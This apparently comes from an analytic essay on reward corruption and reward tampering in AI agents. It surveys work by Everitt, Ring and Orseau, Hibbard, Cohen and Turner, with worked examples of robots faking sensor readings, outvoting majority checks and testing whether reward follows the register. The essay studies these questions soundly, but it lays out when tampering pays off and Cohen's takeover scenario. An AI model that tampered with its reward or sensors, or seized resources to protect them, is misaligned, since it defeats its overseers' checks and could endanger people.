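So far the false readings have concerned the state of the world. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can learn when its reward may be false. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. A corrupt-reward decision process adds a corruption function C, which may alter the reward differently in each state:

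observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s).

In one example, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out in the shower and reports the maximum reward of 1. C turns every true reward into 1 there and changes nothing elsewhere. Unlike ordinary noise, the false reward is the same each time, so averaging over many visits doesn't help.

The agent sees only the observed reward, but its performance depends on the true reward. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, or how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for that environment would. In their No Free Lunch theorem, they prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

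The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change before the agent sees the reward. If the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 when it bakes a cake in one world, it observes the same rewards in the other.

| Activity | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in the first world | True reward in the mirror world |
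|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking a cake | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, its average regret is 0.8(1 − f) in the first world and 0.8f in the mirror world. One of these must be at least 0.4, half the largest possible regret. More experience doesn't help, because every observation fits both worlds equally well.

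Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that some others, such as being back in the laboratory, may be known to be safe. An ordinary agent can still do badly under these assumptions. Suppose there are 100 risky states and up to two may be corrupt. The agent explores them all and settles in the one that looks best. But its observations also fit a world in which the true rewards of the best-looking and worst-looking states are swapped. That world has only two corrupt states, and the agent's average regret in it is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

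This result also covers an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. The agent has the goal its designers intended, but that doesn't make up for being unable to check the evidence and tell which states are corrupt.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the shower produces a false reward, the robot never gets evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues solve this with decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state receive a report about the reward of another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether it is good for it to stand in the shower. In this model, corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report describes. Each place where the agent can receive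 reports therefore acts as a separate channel.

Their example has two states, every reward is 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair below gives the first state's reward, then the second's.

| Kind of feedback | Report received in the first state | Report received in the second state | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, unknown) | (unknown, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

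With decoupled feedback, the reports could be false only if both states were corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0).

The general theorem says that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- the agent can receive reports about that state from at least one place known to be safe, or
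- it can receive them from more than 2q places.

If there are more than 2q reports and at most q are false, the true reports agree with one another and form a majority. The same arithmetic applies to attacked sensors. The two-state example has q = 1 and only two places, so it can't provide the three reports this requires. The agent could learn the rewards only because the two reports agreed. If the reports had been (0, 1) and (1, 1), the agent would have known that one was false but not which.

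The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other and always knows which state it is in. A second theorem shows that, under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that pursues true reward falls towards zero.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can observe each reward from only one place, so the conditions are met only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns by watching a person act gets information mainly about states within a few steps, which may be too few. Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the agent receives them in a safe laboratory. Stories can meet the second, since an agent can hear a story about any situation in many different places. Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents combining several sources of evidence are likely to be the safest.

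That conclusion depends on the sources not sharing a mistake. The theorem treats each room as a separate source, but a person who is wrong about showers will give the robot the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues note that human errors of this kind probably need different assumptions.

They also propose quantilisation, a method for agents that can't cross-check their rewards. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of always going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In a simulated grid with one corrupt square and four good ones, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while a quantilising agent earned about 0.77. With only one good square, the best quantilising agent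 earned 0.38.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) relies on false rewards differing sharply from the rewards around them. In two small simulated environments, its agent learned the best policy despite the corruption, using about twice as much data as an agent that could see the true rewards.

### When the agent can reach its own channels

Each of these guarantees assumes a limit on corruption, such as a maximum chance of a shared fault, number of attacked sensors s or number of corrupt states q. The readings alone can't confirm that the limit is correct. If three of five sensors agree on a false position, the record looks the same as if those three were correct and the other two were wrong.

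Engineers can have good reasons to believe that an outside attacker can corrupt only a limited number of sensor channels, since the attacker may have to get past separate locks and passwords. But when a robot works next to its sensors every day, the number of corrupted channels depends partly on what the robot does.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function is fixed. The robot can discover that the shower gives a false reward, but it can't create new places that do. They leave two cases open. An agent might be able to influence the corruption, for example by building a "delusion box" around itself that controls what it observes, and then q might keep growing. The signal that tells the agent which state it is in might also be false, and then the agent might count several reports from one corrupt place as reports from different places.

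Extra sensors do make deception take more work. Suppose the robot needs ten minutes to hang a photograph in front of a camera. Fooling a majority of three cameras takes two photographs, or 20 minutes, and fooling a majority of 21 takes eleven, or 110 minutes. But the photographs stay up, so the robot has to hang them only once. If a real delivery takes one minute and a faked one takes almost no time, the robot makes up the 110 minutes after about 110 deliveries. The extra cameras may therefore be enough to deter a robot that will work for an hour, but not one that will work for a year.

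The theorems assume that no one interferes with the program that compares the cameras' readings. A robot that can overwrite the reward register does not have to fool the cameras, because it gets its reward however many there are and whatever they show. Decoupled feedback changes what the robot can gain by interfering, and later experiments with decoupled approval tested this on agents that could tamper with their feedback.

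Whether a robot would interfere with its sensors also depends on its goal. If its goal concerns the box, it needs the information from its cameras and has a reason to keep them working. A robot whose goal is the reward number has a reason to corrupt as many channels as it takes to change the result of the vote. The assumption that only a limited number of channels are corrupted is therefore most plausible for a robot that already has the goal its engineers intended.

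## Goals about observations and goals about the world

An agent that plans ahead needs a way to rank the outcomes it expects. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility according to its beliefs. Let the history h be the complete list of the agent's actions and observations, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). An observation-based utility function depends only on the observations:

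u(h) = g(o₁, …, oₜ).

A model-based utility function depends on a variable z in the agent's model of the world, such as whether the box is in the bin. The agent can't see z directly, so it averages over the possible values:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) v(z),

where v(z) is the utility of z and the sum covers every value z could have.

Suppose two robots have the same camera, the same model of the workshop and the same beliefs. The first robot's utility is 1 if the image shows the box in the bin, and the second robot's is 1 if the box is in the bin. Each robot can either try to deliver the box or hang a photograph of the delivered box in front of its camera.

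| Plan | Chance that the image shows the box | Chance that the box is in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the box | 90% | 90% |
| Hang the photograph | 100% | 0% |

The first robot hangs the photograph and the second delivers the box. Teaching the first robot more about the workshop wouldn't change what it does, because it isn't acting on a false belief.

Suppose a scale is added under the bin, and the first robot's utility is 1 only if the image and the weight both indicate the box. To fake both readings, the robot needs the photograph and a brick of the right weight. If the brick is awkward to grip and the robot places it successfully only 80% of the time, delivering the box is the better plan, so both robots deliver it. The scale has changed the first robot's behaviour, but the robot's goal still concerns the readings rather than the box. If practice raised its success with the brick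 above 90%, it would go back to faking the readings.

Both kinds of utility function take the history as input, since it is the only information an agent has. They differ in this example because the model also accounts for the robot's actions. Once the second robot has hung a photograph, its model predicts an image of the box regardless of where the box is, so seeing that image no longer makes the robot more confident that the box is in the bin.

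In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) draw a related distinction while examining the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward signal. They call a goal subjective if it ranks the agent's own histories, so that the agent could find the reward in its observations or compute it from them, and objective if the preferences belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. But an objective goal ranks sequences that contain the designer's experiences, so a photograph could also satisfy it if an engineer watches the bin only through the robot's camera.

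### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which of four idealised agents would choose to deceive themselves. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent can give the box a program that replaces the environment's output with any observation the agent likes.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its total reward, which is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to report the highest possible reward of 1. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and ignoring it is worth at most p r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

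p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.8 without the box, this happens when p reaches about 83%. The argument depends on the agent having explored enough to become that confident.

The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, and its observations determine whether it has succeeded. Its utility halves with every step it takes. Suppose it would need ten steps to reach the goal without the box, but only three to give itself observations that satisfy the goal by using the box. It will then use the box if p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

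The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gets more utility the more possible environments its observations rule out, and it learns little from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but mostly do not give complete proofs.

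The number of sensors doesn't matter here, because the box's program can rewrite the entire observation at once. In a real workshop, each sensor might have to be faked separately. If extra sensors lengthened the goal-seeking agent's deception from three steps to nine, the threshold would rise from 1/128 to 1/2. At ten steps, the deception would have no advantage.

The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see everything else accurately. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Protecting its code would require good information about threats, so an agent may take care of most of its sensors even though its goal is the reward number.

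### Utility computed from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from that model. He gave the example of his dogs, which he could not see but believed were resting in the kitchen. He wanted them to be well, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of their condition.

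His first test case is an environment with three yes/no variables, s, r and v. At each step,

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁,

where "xor" gives "yes" if exactly one of the two variables is "yes". The agent can observe s and v but not r. It can also overwrite both observations with values of its choice, which gives it a delusion box. Its utility is 1 whenever it correctly guesses r.

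Once the agent has learned these rules, it can guess r correctly every time as long as it keeps watching, because r is always the previous value of s. If it overwrites its observations, it has to predict s instead, and the 1% errors accumulate. After a hundred steps without seeing s, its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time, and they would eventually be no better than chance. Hibbard proves that an agent with this utility function does not alter its observations.

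The observations are valuable because of the random errors. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it neither gains nor loses by faking its observations. He also acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. The argument also requires the agent's model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

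### Input tampering in a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to study reward tampering. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and some nodes represent the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable as a means to reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The existence of such a path doesn't prove that the agent has this reason.

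Let Θ be the relation between the position of the box and the camera image. A photograph in front of the lens changes Θ. If the reward depends on the observations, the diagram contains the path

action → Θ → observation → reward,

so the agent may have a reason to tamper with Θ. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area but can see only four squares near it. It can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

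One solution is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The reward function could then reward only the correct series of moves, which in this example is to step up, step right and stop. But a designer who already knew those moves could program them into the agent directly.

The other solution, which follows Hibbard, makes the reward depend on the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses to make predictions. Observations then affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs, so the agent may have a reason to make its observations more informative. This works only if the reward function correctly identifies which belief states represent success. If it counts other belief states as success, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states.

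The belief state must also represent the box, and extra channels can help with this. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent the box only if some possible future observation depends on the box. If a photograph permanently covers the robot's only camera, the box's position doesn't affect anything the robot will observe, so the model can predict its observations without representing the box. If there is also a scale under the bin, the model needs to keep track of the box to predict the scale's readings.

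Further training or tampering might also change the predictive model, so that the same belief state no longer corresponds to the same state of the world. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent may have a reason to preserve its current model if it anticipates such changes. An agent that plans as though it will always use its current model has no reason to influence future ones, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

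### Picking out the right variable

Hibbard had to write the utility function before the agent had learned its model, so he couldn't refer to r by name and instead described it as the environment variable that the agent does not observe. This worked because only one variable in the learned model fitted the description. Hibbard acknowledges that a description might fit no variable, or several. If a real agent's goal were for John Smith to be healthy, its designers would have to supply text, pictures or other information that let the agent find both John Smith and his health in its model.

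A good model of the robot's workshop has variables for the box, the camera image and the number in the reward register. Suppose the engineers try to pick out the box variable by labeling each training episode according to whether the goal was achieved. If all three variables agreed throughout training, the labels fit each of them. Adding a scale may give the robot a more accurate variable for the box, but it also adds a variable for the scale's reading. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an agent can't determine from its observations which of these variables its reward depends on.

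Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an online reference article, illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. A person presses a reward button on seeing the apricot there. In the article's toy problem, E₁ is the intended condition and R is the reward. During training, limits on the agent's actions keep certain other variables at zero, and R = E₁. Once the limits are relaxed, the agent can get R more easily by changing some of those variables than by bringing about E₁. The aim is to design an agent that instead uses its new abilities to bring about E₁ more effectively.

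The toy problem rules out switching off the agent's learning as a solution. It also rules out giving the agent one sensor that it can never interfere with, because an agent that seemed to pursue E₁ might really be pursuing that sensor's reading.

The article also considers an extra channel, Q, which reports when the agent has obtained R by a fake method. Designers could train the agent with Q switched on, then switch it off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid faking in general. But a realistic test must at some point let the agent interfere with Q too. Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in the article that this training might only teach the agent not to interfere with its own reward. If somebody else tampered with the button, he would be more hopeful about an agent that had identified the apricot as the cause of its reward.

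Human goals raise the same difficulty, which John Wentworth calls the pointers problem. According to *The Pointers Problem*, people mostly value latent variables in their models of the world, such as other people's happiness. They want other people to be happy, not just to seem happy. But a variable in someone's model may not correspond to anything in the world or in another agent's model. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do to help.

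Even when the thing a person values exists, their choices reflect only their estimate of it. In one of the post's examples, an AI system asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They give a low rank to worlds whose pictures include news of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI system concludes that they prefer mass killings to go unreported. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one agent's variable has a counterpart in another's model.

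### The models that capable agents must have

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent can't be good at a wide range of tasks without having learned a model of its environment. Their agents receive a goal as an input, together with the history so far, and choose an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n conditions to meet in order, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P of any transition from one state to another to within

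√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, we give the agent either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. For example, we could tell a robot to make the box land in the bin either at least k times in n drops or fewer than k times. A competent robot will choose the alternative more likely to succeed. By varying k and finding where the robot switches, we can estimate how often the box lands in the bin.

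Suppose the box lands in the bin 90% of the time and δ is 0.1. If the robot is this competent at goals with up to 21 conditions, its choices determine the probability to within 0.1. With up to 2,001 conditions, the margin falls to 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error with 21 conditions could be about ten times the probability. A robot could therefore meet the theorem's requirements without knowing that photographs occasionally fall in front of cameras. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is good only at goals for the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

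The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes the state of its environment, so the agent never has to infer the state of the box from evidence. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether sensors of a particular kind are enough to represent the box. It also doesn't determine the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues point out that planning uses a model and a goal to work out a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to work out a goal. Their result uses a policy and a goal to work out a model. The agent needs this model in order to be competent at many goals, which could include both delivering the box and faking the image.

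### What gives a trained agent's goal its content

Hibbard's agent has the goal he wrote for it, but a trained robot's parameters contain no such statement, so something else must determine what its goal is about. Teleosemantic theories use the history of selection or training to explain what beliefs and perceptions are about, and some philosophers explain desires in a similar way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the view in Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning. For example, thirst would be a desire for water because when an animal is thirsty, getting water strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory, on which an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. A creature could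 then have desires even if it couldn't move or feel, which many people will probably find outlandish, according to the encyclopedia. Millikan and Papineau start from action instead, and hold, roughly, that a desire has the function of bringing about its own satisfaction, whether or not it succeeds.

In the box example, the judgement "box in bin" drives the robot's learning. If we count the program that makes this judgement as part of the robot, then on Schroeder's theory the robot desires whatever the judgement represents. Extra channels could then help determine what the robot desires by making the judgement about the box and not the image. Oddly, though, the theory also implies that the robot wants the box in the bin even if it has learned to hang photographs and now does nothing else, as long as the judgement still represents the box.

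Theories of this kind also differ over which part of the reward system matters. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) says that Arpaly and Schroeder's version identifies a desire with what the system treats as a reward when it arrives. Pober instead identifies it with what the system expects to be rewarding. A robot that has never come across a photograph would get a reward if one fell in front of its camera, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory it may already desire what the photograph provides. On Pober's theory, it wouldn't desire this until it had learned to expect a reward from it.

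Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's ideas to artificial systems. On Dretske's account of action, an internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, and the agent must learn to respond to that state partly because of this correlation. For example, a bird learns to peck when its visual system indicates a red pellet, because pecking then gets it food. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that learned to classify images from labelled examples, also meets these conditions but doesn't pursue any goal, since its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next.

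A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it encounters next, and its training gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. Butlin concludes that a system has goals if its learning process selects outputs for their contribution to reward over whole episodes. Because having goals depends on how the system learned, an agent keeps its goals when training stops. A network that learned to copy the agent's behaviour would have no goals, even if it behaved identically. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* also argues that agents that use a model to search through possible futures may act for reasons.

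### The outcome or the signal

Butlin holds that when learning preserves a feature, the feature's function is to produce the effect that caused learning to preserve it. When the robot delivers a box, its behaviour has at least two effects: it puts the box in the bin, and it puts a 1 in the reward register. Producing either effect could be the function of the behaviour, and so the robot's goal.

The case for the signal is that training responds to the register. If the camera fails during a successful delivery, training doesn't strengthen the behaviour. Let U be the event that training strengthens the robot's recent behaviour, R the number in the register and W the state of the bin. Then

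P(U | R, W) = P(U | R).

Once we know what the register holds, the state of the bin makes no further difference. Butlin's definition also favours the signal, because it explains an agent's actions by how they contribute to greater reward.

One reason to think the goal is about the outcome is that the robot obtained its rewards by delivering boxes. Selection can favour both of these effects, as Neander accepted for the toad, so the behaviour's function may be to produce the reward by putting the box in the bin. The reward system also has a history. Butlin notes that learning processes get their functions from natural selection or design. Engineers installed the camera to detect the box and would replace it if it stopped doing so. An animal that found poisonous food rewarding would tend to leave fewer offspring. If we take this history into account, a robot that earns reward with a photograph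 is exploiting a malfunction.

The strength of this argument depends on how the engineers choose which robots to keep. Keeping those that earn the most reward selects for the signal again, while checking the bin selects for boxes. The joint and contact data in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments could provide a check of the second kind.

Even if the argument succeeds, it may only establish which behaviour counts as a mistake. Calling the photograph a malfunction doesn't mean the robot will avoid it. Butlin says his account of goals isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour in animals differs from habit. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know what its behaviour is organised to bring about. We can't learn this from the training history if the box and the signal always went together in training.

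Extra sensor channels affect the two arguments only if the reward depends on those channels. If the reward depends on a scale as well as the camera, there are fewer episodes in which the signal doesn't match the actual state of the box, and the argument that the learned objective refers to the outcome is somewhat stronger.

But a program still combines all the readings into one number before training uses them, so the equation above holds for a hundred sensors as well as for one. If several sensors can each produce a 1 in the register, Dretske's argument about multiple routes may show that the 1 is about the box. But the robot's goal could still be the 1 itself, just as a student can want a good grade without wanting the knowledge it is supposed to measure.

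## The argument that no observation separates the reward from what it stands for

A capable enough agent could investigate whether its reward depends on the box or only on the number in its reward register. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that the agent's evidence could never show that the reward depends on the box, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would therefore try to control the signal.

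### The display and the camera

Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. The number is always correct, so the example leaves aside the problem of measuring what people want. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The display hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the display, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera captures. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, after the philosophical problem of distal content. He adds that the agent could form similar hypotheses about later links in the chain, such as the number sent down a wire.

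Let D be the display hypothesis and C the camera hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the agent has seen some data:

P(D | data) / P(C | data) = [P(D) / P(C)] × [P(data | D) / P(data | C)].

Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident in the display hypothesis, so the odds are 9 to 1. In ordinary episodes both hypotheses predict the same reward, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After a million such episodes the odds are still 9 to 1.

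The agent can separate the hypotheses by holding paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.3. The reward is then 1. If the agent allows a 1% chance that a glitch would produce this result under the display hypothesis, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, and its confidence in that hypothesis drops from 90% to about 8%. A second test with the same result brings that confidence below 0.1%.

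No test can have the opposite result, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. If engineers ran a cable directly from the display to the agent, covering the camera would refute the camera hypothesis. But the agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever number comes out of the cable. The reward has to arrive somewhere, and the hypothesis that reward is the number arriving there fits every possible observation. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by "the sending of the reward itself; no observation can refute that".

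Ordinary data leave the odds unchanged only if the camera makes no mistakes that the agent can notice. Suppose the camera's image is wrong in two of every hundred episodes, and the agent can notice these errors using a second camera that does not affect its reward. Under the display hypothesis, with a 2% allowance for errors, the rewards in a hundred episodes have a probability of 0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02², or about 0.00006. Under the camera hypothesis, they have a probability of 1. A hundred ordinary episodes therefore shift the odds towards the camera hypothesis by a factor of about 18,000, without any deliberate test. So an extra observation channel that does not affect the reward can help the agent discover that its reward follows the signal.

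### Six assumptions

This ambiguity alone is not enough for the argument, because an agent might never run the test. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists and defends the paper's six assumptions.

| | Assumption | An agent for which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do | One that gets high reward without modelling where reward comes from |
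| 2 | It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | One that avoids actions whose results it can't predict |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis and in favour of the display hypothesis | One that knows only about chess |
| 4 | It can test the hypotheses cheaply | One that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | One sealed in a room with its operator until the episode ends |
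| 6 | An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any winnable game | One that is not much more capable than people |

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and adopts the camera hypothesis. The last two concern what it does next. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and that this would leave too little energy for people to survive. Cohen accepts that a less advanced agent would have reason to behave, because people would notice its interference and switch it off.

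Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 depend on one another. Suppose that honest work earns 0.8 per step, that a fake earns 1, and that a test costs one step's work. If the display hypothesis is true, testing loses 0.8. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.2 at each of its N remaining steps. With q as the probability of the camera hypothesis, the test is worthwhile if

0.2Nq > 0.8(1 − q), or q / (1 − q) > 4/N.

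With five steps left, q has to be above 44%, but with a thousand steps left, 0.4% is enough. Cohen's example of an agent that shouldn't run the test is one with five rewards to come and odds of a billion to one. At those odds and one step per second, the test would become worthwhile for an agent that planned about 127 years ahead. So the argument requires only that the agent's bias against the camera hypothesis is small compared with the number of steps it cares about, even if the agent finds that hypothesis unlikely.

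Cohen thinks a chess program could have a large enough bias, because "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a far shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating the game, and a memory cell recording the result. He expects such cases to be the exception among advanced agents. His personal estimates, which he deliberately biased towards optimism, are a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of the agents built by people who make no effort to avoid his argument, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

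### What more channels do to the agent's starting point

If no observation can favour the world over the register, any preference for the world has to come from the learner's bias. Extra channels might create that preference if the learner is biased towards simple hypotheses. One formal version of this bias assigns a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ to a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe, so each extra bit halves the weight.

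Suppose the robot's reward depends on a camera, a scale and a touch sensor. A goal about the readings has to specify a value for each sensor, so it gets longer with every sensor added, while the goal "the box is in the bin" stays the same length. In the disjunction problem, a longer list of stimuli always fitted the facts at least as well as the distant object did, but a preference for simplicity penalises the list for its length.

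The objection is that a goal about the number in the register is equally short for one sensor and for a hundred, so the robot doesn't need a list. In his essay, Cohen describes an agent that receives each observation and its reward as a pair. Its designers could then define its goal as "the second entry", without mentioning sensors.

Which argument holds depends on what the agent's model of the world already includes. The figures below are invented, but they show which description lengths change with the number of sensors. They are based on 40 bits to describe the box being in the bin, 15 for each sensor and 20 for the register. If the agent's model already includes the sensors and the register, a goal only has to point to them. If it doesn't, a hypothesis about the readings or the register also has to describe how the box affects them, so it includes the 40 bits for the box.

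| What reward depends on | Already modelled, 1 sensor | Already modelled, 9 sensors | Not yet modelled, 1 sensor | Not yet modelled, 9 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The list of readings | 15 | 135 | 55 | 175 |
| The register | 20 | 20 | 75 | 195 |

When the agent has already modelled everything, nine sensors make the list of readings 95 bits longer than the description of the box, so the list is no longer a plausible alternative. But the register is still 20 bits shorter than the box, which makes it about a million times as probable. When the agent has not yet modelled the sensors and the register, the box is favoured over the register by 35 bits with one sensor and by 155 with nine. In the calculation above, even with a 35-bit difference, the agent would test only if it had more than about 137 billion steps left.

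The simplicity argument is therefore sound against goals about individual sensors, but it works against goals about the register only if the agent knows little about the machinery behind its reward. Cohen gives two reasons to expect advanced agents to know a lot about it. Useful work in the real world often requires understanding computers and cameras, and he expects developers to build agents on top of pretrained world models. Richer observation can add to this knowledge. For example, a robot that can see the workshop's computers may learn about the register sooner than one that can see only the bin.

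But a robot that handles boxes all day may need only 10 bits to specify the box and still need 20 for the register. The box would then be about a thousand times as probable as the register, enough to discourage a test for roughly an hour at one step per second. In many reinforcement-learning systems, moreover, the reward goes only to the training algorithm and is never an input to the policy network. Such an agent can't have "the second entry" as a goal, and it would have to learn about the register as it would any other object in the world.

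Designers could also try to give the agent more informative feedback. For example, people could tell it how good the world would be after hypothetical sequences of actions and observations. Cohen replies that a person judging such a sequence couldn't tell whether the actions had secretly started a second agent that falsified the observations, so the agent would learn to value sequences that look good to the person.

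Designers could also write the goal in terms of the agent's beliefs instead of having the agent learn it from feedback. Everitt and colleagues proposed this to prevent input tampering. Cohen calls it unworkable in general because designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world by hand. That seems too strong, since Hibbard's agent learned its own model and its designer only had to describe the right variable, though that may be hard in a large model.

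### Whether a trained agent wants reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes the idea that a trained agent tries to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it preferred being rewarded without eating pizza to eating pizza without being rewarded.

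Turner holds that training generally doesn't produce such agents, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. On his website, TurnTrout, he imagines an AI that has earned rewards for dealing with trash and then learns that pressing a button would trigger the same kind of update. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future. But training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, not thoughts about causing updates, so it has no motive to press the button. Turner adds that if reward inevitably became a learner's goal, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict.

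Cohen answers with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out early what raises the score in each game and then pursue it. Cohen concludes that an agent can't be extremely good at getting reward across many settings without trying to get it. He also rejects the comparison with people, who mostly don't pursue the reward signals in their own brains. He argues that many human desires are innate, so people are not pure reinforcement learners.

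The video games show that a capable agent must treat the score as evidence of what to do, but not that it would value a score it had faked. A person can study the score closely to learn a game and have no interest in editing the file that stores it. In Cohen's terms, that player is convinced that reward comes only from playing well, which requires a large bias against the alternative. The two sides differ less on this point than they seem to, because assumption 3 fails for a learner like Turner's. They disagree about how often training produces such a learner.

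Turner and Cohen also have different learners in mind. Turner's essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. In a comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he notes he had already granted that AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, maximises reward in theory. LawZero's short biography, *Michael Cohen*, limits Cohen's finding to algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term using a learned model. Both could be right about the learners they describe. The difficult case is a system that learns by policy gradients but also reasons in words about its plans, as large language models can.

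In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner withdraws part of the argument and says he considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also worries that a model trained on claims that smart AIs always pursue reward may pursue it as a result.

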